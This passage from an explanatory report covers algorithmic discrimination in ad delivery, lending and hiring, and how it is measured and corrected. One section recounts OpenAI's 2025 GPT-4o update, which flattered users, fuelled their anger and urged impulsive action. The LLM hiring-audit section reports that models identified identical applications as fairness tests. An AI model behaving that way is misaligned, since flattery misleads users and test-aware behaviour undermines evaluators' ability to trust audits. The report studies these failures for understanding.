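European regulators acted on simpler tests by Global Witness, a campaign group. It posted ads for real vacancies on Facebook and let the platform choose who saw them. In Britain, Global Witness found that men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for receptionist jobs, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann in a complaint there.

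The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on that complaint on 18 February 2025 and found prohibited indirect discrimination. It treated the display of job ads as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law and accepted that the tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm but did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Prakken d'Oliveira report that the Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to neutralise the effect.

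The complainants did not have to separate qualifications from other causes, which the 2021 method does. Once they had shown a large gap, Meta had to explain it. An outsider with a small advertising budget can therefore produce enough evidence to shift the burden of proof to any company whose system runs in Europe.

On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des Droits, France's rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion after a complaint by two women's organisations and Global Witness. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and gave Meta three months to act. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

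The Dutch body issued an opinion, and the French one "recommended" measures, in the words of NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. A complainant who wants an enforceable order still has to get one from a court. In October 2026, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, cited the Institute's decision as confirmation that Meta discriminates, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. It is unclear whether Meta has changed how it delivers job ads in Europe in response to either decision.

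Meta has said it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. But in the tests, Facebook chose who saw the ads, so such a ban would not have changed the results.

### Meta's correction for housing ads

In the United States, the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads, and the two sides settled in June 2022. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed. Meta also agreed to correct the ad delivery itself by building what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

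The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with a baseline, which is that group's share of all the ad views that people in the ad's possible audience received over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If women received 60% of an ad's views and men 40%, and the baseline was an even split, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. Roughly one view in ten would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Because the baseline counts views, people who use Facebook heavily count for more than people who rarely log in.

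While the ad runs, the system measures the variance repeatedly. A machine-learning module then raises or lowers a multiplier on the bid for each possible viewer, which changes the ad's chance of winning that auction. The module works from the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, and doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used sex and race directly. Meta still needs both to measure the variance, so it takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

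For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81%.

In a 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside Meta. Meta applies it to any ad that an advertiser declares as housing, so the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads for other products and declared one ad in each pair as housing. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The corrected variance was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. Gaps by sex were mostly small even without the correction. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. This favours the system somewhat, since those ads' audiences will tend to be close to their own average.

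On average, the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people, and the price of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less than they would have without the correction. Researchers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it appeared to do much less there. Without correction, the hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60–65% Black. The figure was 43–44%, close to the estimated baseline, when the researchers declared the ad as housing, and 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad. They tested only one ad with three audiences, so the results are better evidence that there is a difference than of how large it is.

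Meta could also meet the targets and still get poor results. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has an even split of views, so it can have no variance by sex. Each ad also counts equally, whatever its size. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, which would exempt about 79% of all views. They don't say that Meta does this. An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance, but works from summaries that Meta provides and receives no information on costs.

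Part of the extra cost was avoidable. The same researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did with the same money. Employers can't easily copy the method. Facebook rejected Lambrecht and Tucker's separate STEM campaigns for men and women because its rules bar job ads aimed at one sex. Meta could split budgets for advertisers, but it would then be using sex and race openly, and Lambrecht and Tucker describe the law on such attempts to restore balance as unsettled.

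Court oversight of Meta's ad system was due to run through June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the Variance Reduction System now that this period has ended.

### A chatbot trained on approval

Optimising for users' approval can also have side effects. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of candour.

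In one stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt. Each response is scored using reward signals, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. There are many signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

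Giving approval more weight can favour flattery even if nobody intends to reward it and the main signal's scores stay the same. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.86 to 0.63. If approval has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70.

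OpenAI's account is similar. Its early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the update's sycophancy. Results from the standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Thumbs-up ratings were among the measures in that trial, so it was liable to miss the same flaws as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the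 users' response was positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to a trial before launch. It also committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials give good results.

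### Penalty, constraint or correction

Developers have three main ways to control a side effect they know about. They can add it to the objective as a penalty, set a limit that the system must respect, or monitor the results and correct them. The market of 60,000 views makes these three methods easier to compare.

Suppose the objective becomes total views minus a penalty for each view by men in excess of the number by women. Starting from 20,000 views by men and 10,000 by women, the software can give up 1,000 views by men at $6 and buy 750 by women at $8. The total falls by 250 and the gap by 1,750. If the penalty is less than one-seventh of a view, the exchange would lower the objective, so the software doesn't make it. If the penalty is any higher, the software keeps exchanging until the audience is balanced. With the wider range of prices in a real market, the gap would shrink more gradually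 as the penalty rose, but a developer still couldn't tell from the size of a penalty how large a gap would remain.

A penalty has the advantage of flexibility. The system can close a gap when that sacrifices little and tolerate one when closing it would sacrifice a lot, which suits side effects whose harm is a matter of degree. But the penalty's influence depends on everything else in the objective. OpenAI's main reward signal lost influence when the company introduced other changes alongside it, and a penalty for flattery could lose influence in the same way.

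A constraint states the acceptable result directly. If men may receive at most 55% of views, the $160 budget buys about 29,000 views, around 1,000 fewer than before. A regulator or buyer can read and check that limit, and no gain in clicks can justify exceeding it. A constraint is therefore the better choice where a law or policy already defines an unacceptable gap. But a limit on shares of views can be met by levelling down or by repeated views from the same few people. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the number of people reached in each group and adding a second constraint that the total must not fall.

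Monitoring and correction can work on a system that is too complicated to redesign, and can respond when users or competing advertisers change. The Dutch ruling requires something of this kind. But the correction starts only after the side effect has appeared. Meta's correction system took a few hours to have an effect, which is a long time for an ad that runs for a day, and people used the flattering GPT-4o for several days. The organisation also needs data on the groups it wants to protect, and has to decide who will be worse off. In tests of Meta's system, advertisers faced higher prices and users saw fewer ads, although Meta could absorb some of the cost by changing how it sets prices in these auctions.

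Imana and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. That would deal with the skew that arises when a platform uses an ad's picture, such as one of a lumberjack, to predict who will find the ad relevant. The price difference that Lambrecht and Tucker found would remain, because retailers would still be bidding to show ads to the same women.

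These methods can be combined. A job-ad platform could limit the gap between groups in how many people an ad reaches, then monitor whether each campaign stays within that limit. A chatbot developer can't yet define flattery precisely enough to rule it out in every answer, but can refuse to release a model that scores badly on a test for it. OpenAI now says it will do this.

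## Measuring unequal effects and finding a less discriminatory design

Organisations have to measure a gap between groups before they can limit it. US lenders have been doing this the longest, because laws against credit discrimination have applied to their scoring models for about 50 years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers who work in the field. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination, but testing methods varied widely.

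### Choosing groups and estimating who belongs to them

The law lists protected characteristics. Combinations of them are worth checking too, since a gap that affects Black women can be hard to see in the averages for women and for Black applicants. Lenders test mostly for gaps by race and sex. One engineer told researchers (Black and colleagues) that firms were "not very interested" in testing for other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied.

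Except in mortgage lending, US lenders generally don't know applicants' race. Many estimate it from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 2.4/2.8, or 86%. The method is least reliable for people whose names or neighbourhoods are unusual for their group. If their finances are unusual too, the measured gap will be wrong. Regulators have accepted the method anyway. According to Black and colleagues, this gives lenders a reason not to ask applicants their race.

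### One lending model, measured four ways

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, 800 of whom would repay, and 1,000 from group B, 600 of whom would repay. Its model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as either 90% or 40%, and the lender approves everyone rated at 90%. The numbers are invented, and a real lender would not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

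| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 240 |
| Refused, would default | 120 | 360 |

Here a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 80% | 40% |
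| False negative rate (FNR) | refused repayers ÷ all repayers | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 40% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 90% | 90% |

The selection-rate ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 40/80 = 0.50. Lenders call it the adverse impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, from US agencies' 1978 employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact.

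The false negative rate is 30 percentage points higher for group B, and its reliable borrowers are four times as likely to be refused as those in group A. People who will default are more likely to get a loan if they belong to group A, where the false positive rate is 30 points higher.

Calibration by group requires that, for every score r,

P(repays | score = r, group A) = P(repays | score = r, group B) = r.

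The model passes because, in both groups, 90% of the people with a score of 90% repay, as do 40% of those with a score of 40%. Some lenders would test no further. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers a model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical difference between the groups. This model could pass that check while approving group B at half the rate of group A.

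### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that no redesign can remove all these gaps at once if the groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect. Let p be the share of a group that would repay. As shares of the whole group, approved repayers are p × (1 − FNR) and approved defaulters are (1 − p) × FPR. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Combining these gives

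FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40% for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. If both groups had the same PPV and FNR, their different values of p would give them different false positive rates, unless the model's approved applicants never defaulted or it approved no reliable borrowers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its repayment rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the example, people who would repay have an average score of 85% in group A and 70% in group B.

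The lender could equalise selection rates by approving 600 people from each group. It would turn away 200 applicants from group A with scores of 90% and accept 200 from group B with scores of 40%. The number of loans would stay at 1,200, but defaults would rise from 120 to 220, and PPV in group B would fall to 73%. Of the 200 extra borrowers in group B, 80 would repay loans they could not get before, and 120 would default.

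The proofs show that groups can't be equal on every measure at once, but they allow the gaps to be small. A lender that found better information about group B might identify many of the 240 reliable borrowers it now refuses.

### Which measure suits which decision

The selection-rate ratio doesn't require data on outcomes, so it is useful for an initial legal check and in hiring, where the recorded outcomes may be past managers' biased choices. It can't show whether the rejected applicants were good candidates.

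False negatives matter most when the main harm is missing out, as with loans or disease screening. They are hard to count in lending because only approved applicants get the chance to repay. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, call this the selective labels problem. In fraud investigations, a positive result is an accusation, so the false positive rate (the share of innocent people flagged) is usually the most important measure.

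Calibration by group suits scores that someone, such as a doctor discussing treatment, will read as probabilities, but it is a weak test on its own. If 60% of group B have the predicted outcome, a model that gives everyone in the group a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated for that group, yet a threshold of 70% would exclude all of them. The equal-score test described earlier is more suitable for allocating scarce places in a care programme.

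### Testing for chance and tracing the gap

A gap in a small sample may be chance. A common test for approval rates is

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where s_A and s_B are the two rates, s is the rate for both groups combined, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. If the groups really had equal chances of approval, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in 20.

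Suppose a small branch approves 16 of 20 applicants from group A and 12 of 20 from group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only 1.4, so the gap could easily be chance. A national lender that approves 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49% of 100,000 from another has a z of 4.5. Its gap is almost certainly real, but its ratio is 0.98, which passes the rule. Testers need to consider both the size of a gap and the evidence that it exists. They should also allow for the number of tests they run, since 20 tests at the 5% significance level will produce about one false alarm if there are no real gaps.

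Most of the lenders interviewed used drop-one analysis to find the source of a gap. They removed one input, retrained the model and checked how accuracy and the gap changed. If removing "years at current address" narrows the approval gap by 14 points and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, the lender can probably do without that input.

Drop-one analysis works less well when inputs overlap. If rent payments and years at an address carry much the same information, removing either may change little because the model can still use the other. Removing both might reveal the effect, but a model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to test. One engineer called drop-one "an old school method" and said it no longer works.

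### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In US law, a less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Such alternatives often exist because two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The invented lender's model makes 440 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, and 240 of them are refusals of reliable borrowers in group B. Another model might also make 440 mistakes but spread them more evenly between the groups.

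The search starts with a set of models that differ in their inputs, settings or random starting point. The developer plots each model's accuracy against its disparity on data not used in training, then chooses the model with the smallest disparity whose loss of accuracy is within a stated tolerance. The lender's candidates might look like this.

| Model | Accuracy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio |
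|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 78.0% | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 2. New random starting point | 77.9% | 78% | 45% | 0.58 |
| 3. Without years at address | 77.6% | 76% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 4. Small penalty for disparity | 77.2% | 74% | 54% | 0.73 |
| 5. Large penalty for disparity | 74.0% | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |

Only model 5 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but it loses four percentage points of accuracy. With a tolerance of one point, the lender would choose model 4, and with no tolerance it would keep the original model. The tolerance can determine the lender's choice, so there is good reason to set it before anyone sees the candidates.

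Models 4 and 5 come from adding disparity to the training objective. The developer looks for the model f that minimises

L(f) + λ × D(f),

where L is the loss (here the error rate), D is the gap in approval rates, and λ is the weight on the gap. With λ = 0.1, the original model scores 0.220 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.260, and model 4 scores 0.228 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.248, the lowest of the five. With λ = 0.5, model 5 has the lowest score.

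The lenders who searched most thoroughly trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1–2% loss in performance, while others accepted no loss. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common performance measure because the original scored 0.50. The interviewee added that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would reduce discrimination.

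### The case for a duty to search

In a US disparate impact claim, the claimant first shows that a practice has a disparate impact. If the company then justifies the practice, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that the company should have to look for alternatives before it uses a model. Developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one, so comparing disparities as well adds little work. Claimants usually lack the data, money and system access to find alternatives themselves. A company would also struggle to show that its model is necessary if it could easily have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

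The proposed duty would require a company to collect or estimate people's group membership, test for disparities before and after launch, search for less discriminatory alternatives, record why it stopped searching, and have a process for adopting the alternatives it finds. How much the company should spend would depend on its resources, the size of the disparity and what others in the industry do.

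Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It then searched for less discriminatory alternatives by trying different subsets of the model's inputs and adjusting its settings. It treated an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's, and found several that qualified. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The process took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Outsiders can therefore find alternatives, but the search is slow and requires the company's cooperation, and the two sides may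 still disagree about what counts as equally good.

Companies object that a search for a less discriminatory model could go on for ever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. A company stops when the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The reduction can't exceed the current best model's disparity, so the company multiplies that disparity by an upper estimate of the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. If the best model's disparity is 6 points and that chance is at most 5%, the expected reduction is at most 0.3 points.

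In tests on public credit, housing and employment data, retrained models often differed by about 20 percentage points in disparity but by less than five in accuracy. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. The researchers trained about 4 million models for an estimated $165 in total. But they used samples of only 3,000 records, and they expect a lender with far more data to see less variation between models and pay more for each one.

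### Proving that an alternative exists, or does not

Retraining at random can miss a better model. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) search systematically among linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone above a cut-off. Their program minimises the largest gap in false negatives between groups while keeping the overall false negative and false positive rates no higher than the original model's, or within a stated allowance above them. Constraining both error rates protects profit better than constraining overall accuracy, because a bad loan usually costs a lender more than turning down a good one.

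The program uses integer programming, which can handle exact counts of mistakes, whereas most training methods use smoother approximations. It returns the best model found so far and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve on the same data. If the model's gap equals that limit, the search is complete, and a lender can show that no linear model would do better on those data, though a different kind of model or additional inputs still might.

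Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two kinds of original model and three lending conditions. In one audit, the program cut the gap in false negative rates between people with thin and fuller credit files from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, while both overall error rates fell slightly. The program found a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and the improvement held on separate test data in 15.

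Some of the results on the audit data look too good. In a German dataset of 1,000 loans, one original model refused 36.2% of the people who would have repaid, and the alternative refused none. The program could adjust 56 inputs but had only about 200 loans to search on, so it probably fitted chance patterns in that sample.

### When the gains disappear on new data

Laufer and colleagues illustrate this problem with an extreme case, a rule that approves only those people in the development data who repaid, but every applicant since launch. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A claimant who can see both datasets can nearly always construct a model that beats the company's on those data. The paper therefore defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate, with a significantly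 smaller disparity, on people it has not yet scored. Applying this definition requires judgement, for instance about whether a complicated model has merely memorised its data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 10,000 models for each method and repeatedly drew up to 100 of them. Each time, they chose the model with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data and measured its gap again on another. On US census data, where the task was to predict high income, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method, and every reduction was statistically significant. No reduction was significant on the German credit data, because the dataset is small and the original gap was slight, so the chosen model's smaller gap was often due to chance.

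Even a careful search will sometimes reject the model that later proves the least discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against penalising companies that considered and rejected such a model, because penalties would discourage them from searching.

They also examine the defence that fairness must reduce accuracy. In the lending example, suppose the lender knew who would repay and approved 600 reliable borrowers from each group. Its only errors would be refusing 200 reliable borrowers in group A, so it would be 90% accurate with no gap in approval rates, compared with 78% accuracy for the original model. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when a model is already very accurate. The example shows that better decisions are possible in principle, but the lender's data may not be good enough to find them. Finding the best model can also take an impractical amount of computing,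 although Laufer and colleagues prove that a close approximation is feasible when the population is fully known.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this uncertainty with a formal test of whether a finite sample gives enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that no alternative exists.

### Language models that rank job applicants

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to assess applicants without training a model of their own. Researchers usually audit these systems by changing only the name on an application. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 profiles in each field and submitted each one under 40 names chosen to suggest a race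 and sex. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

Some of the rankings contained the same profile under four names. The models always ranked these applicants equal, as the instructions allowed, and also did so when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such requests were for, the models usually answered that they were fairness or bias tests. Identical applications therefore provided no evidence of how the models rank real candidates. In other rankings, the researchers mixed profiles of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list.

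None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the mixed hiring rankings, Black and white applicants differed by an estimated 0.03 of a place, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.20. With further rankings, the estimate fell to 0.008, and a penalty larger than 0.052 of a place became unlikely. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size an earlier study reported. Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any racial difference the researchers measured. An employer can correct for this order effect by shuffling the list and averaging several rankings.

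*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested yes-or-no screening on a larger scale, with 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. The study can't establish a trend because it includes only one model from 2023, but it shows that the direction of bias depends on the model, so an employer that switches models needs a new audit.

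Names may also be too weak a signal. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of six models whose weights anyone can download, most of the effect came from stating candidates' sex or race outright. Job adverts that stressed traits such as drive and independence lowered female candidates' scores, and adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered non-white candidates' scores by more.

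All three studies measure how a model responds to signs of race or sex, which is different from its disparate impact. A model could ignore names and still reject women more often than men because it marks down career breaks. To detect that, an employer has to compare selection rates among its real applicants.

### Race and sex as inputs

Leaving race and sex out of a model to prevent discrimination can lead to worse decisions for the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk with and without race, using survey data on 18,000 US adults. They assumed that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%.

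For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimated a risk of 1.15%, too low for screening. The real rate among Asian patients with that estimated risk was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, the model estimated 1.9%, but the real rate was 1.3%. Overall, the model without race would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients despite an expected benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients for whom the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

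Forcing equal screening rates would also cause harm. With race included, a 1.5% threshold selects 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would need thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. They would then miss Asian patients who should be screened and test white patients who don't need it.

This is a strong argument for using race in that decision, though Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge reasons against it, such as the risk of encouraging a belief that race determines biology. The argument doesn't carry over easily to other decisions. The survey included laboratory tests, so its record of diabetes depended less on who had seen a doctor. With a biased target such as arrests, adding race could make the model reproduce the bias more closely. A high predicted risk of diabetes also leads to help, whereas a high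 predicted risk of default leads to a refusal. If members of group B repay less often than members of group A with similar credit records, adding group membership to a lending model would raise group B's predicted risk. But if women repay more often than men with the same records, a model that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk.

In US lending, basing a decision on race or sex is disparate treatment, even if it would make the prediction more accurate. Many lenders also keep group data away from the people who build models. One engineer told Black and colleagues that if a model failed its disparity test, the developers had to change it without seeing the analysis. Another lender gives developers a tool that estimates disparity but limits how often they can run it, for fear that repeated runs would let race influence the model indirectly.

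Choosing among finished models is less contentious. Developers use group data to compare the candidates, and the chosen model never receives an applicant's race or sex. In their 2024 paper, Black and colleagues argue that this is lawful because no individual decision depends on the applicant's race, but they accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The disparity penalty in models 4 and 5 is one such training method. Some lenders have used group data in training anyway, and one engineer who did so found it "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis". The most cautious method may therefore leave a larger gap than necessary. Lenders may also have less reason to take the risk now, because the US consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its credit rules.

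## Setting the limits of use and enforcing them

An organisation that relies on accuracy or fairness tests has to say where the results stop applying and keep the system within those limits. Organisations usually set the limits in a statement of intended use. The statement helps only if it excludes some uses, because otherwise no use could breach it.

### A statement that someone can check

A testable statement of the limits of use covers the decision, the population, the source and quality of the inputs, the user, the setting, the threshold, the excluded cases and the foreseeable misuse. The example below is for an invented system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

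| | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Supports better eye care | Whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist within four weeks; not for diagnosing other eye diseases or choosing treatment |
| Population | People with diabetes | Adults aged 18 to 80 with a recorded diagnosis of diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease |
| Inputs | Retinal images | Two colour photographs of each eye, from camera model A or B, with a quality score of at least 0.8 |
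| User | Health-care professionals | Nurses and technicians who have passed the clinic's course in the past 12 months |
| Setting | Any point of care | Diabetes clinics that can get a specialist appointment within four weeks |
| Threshold | Adjustable to local needs | Refer at a score of 0.30 or above; any change needs a new local test and the clinical safety lead's signature |
| Excluded cases | None stated | Pregnancy, previous eye surgery or sudden loss of vision: refer without using the score |
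| Foreseeable misuse | None stated | Treating a low score as an all-clear for glaucoma; using phone photographs; ranking the specialist's waiting list by score |

Suppose a nurse photographs a pregnant patient's eyes with a phone and runs the system. The vague version allows this, but under the testable version it breaks two limits, and anyone with the record can see this. The clinic can also count breaches. If it logs 400 uses in a month, including 12 with phone photographs and 5 others on excluded patients, about 4% were out of scope.

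Each limit should follow from evidence or from what the clinic can do. If testing included only nine patients over 80, the upper age limit should be 80, even if the developer expects the system to work on older people. The setting includes an available specialist appointment because a referral doesn't help a patient who can't see a specialist.

Foreseeable misuse is the hardest part of the limits of use to write from an office. The people who will use the system are a better source, especially if someone asks them what they would do when the camera breaks or the specialist is on leave.

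### How use spreads

Developers learn early to value code that they can reuse, but a system designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call the failure to recognise this risk the portability trap. They note that the same type of algorithm can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work, because developers receive each problem as a table of inputs and outcomes.

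Moving a system to a new setting can change the consequences of its errors and the relevant concerns about fairness, as well as the data. A false positive in a CV screen makes a little extra work for the employer at interview, while in a criminal court it can keep someone locked up. Even two courts may have different concerns about fairness. Selbst and colleagues consider statistical methods for adapting a model to a new place too narrow to capture such differences, because these methods treat the move as a change in the pattern of inputs and outcomes.

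Use of the eye-disease system could spread beyond the setting it was tested for in several ways. A clinic might start using it on a new population, such as teenagers. A manager might sort the specialist's waiting list by score, although the model learned to detect disease, not to predict who will lose their sight soonest. The score would then be used for a new decision, as with crime-risk scores in sentencing. The supplier might release a version for patients to use at home, without a nurse who knows that sudden loss of vision needs urgent care whatever the score. Or the clinic might replace a broken camera with a cheaper one. All of these changes can happen without anyone altering the software, so checking its version number would not detect them.

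A tool's use also spreads when people give its score more weight than its designers intended. Selbst and colleagues point out that judges who receive a risk score as a recommendation sometimes defer to it, sometimes ignore it and sometimes depart from it in biased ways. Any of these responses can undo a guarantee about the tool. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for one group but releases 10 of the 20 in the other, the detention rates are 20% and 10%.

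### Rite Aid's face recognition

Poor inputs and over-trusted alerts were both central to a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. According to Retail Dive, the company disputed some of them and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC says it ran in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020.

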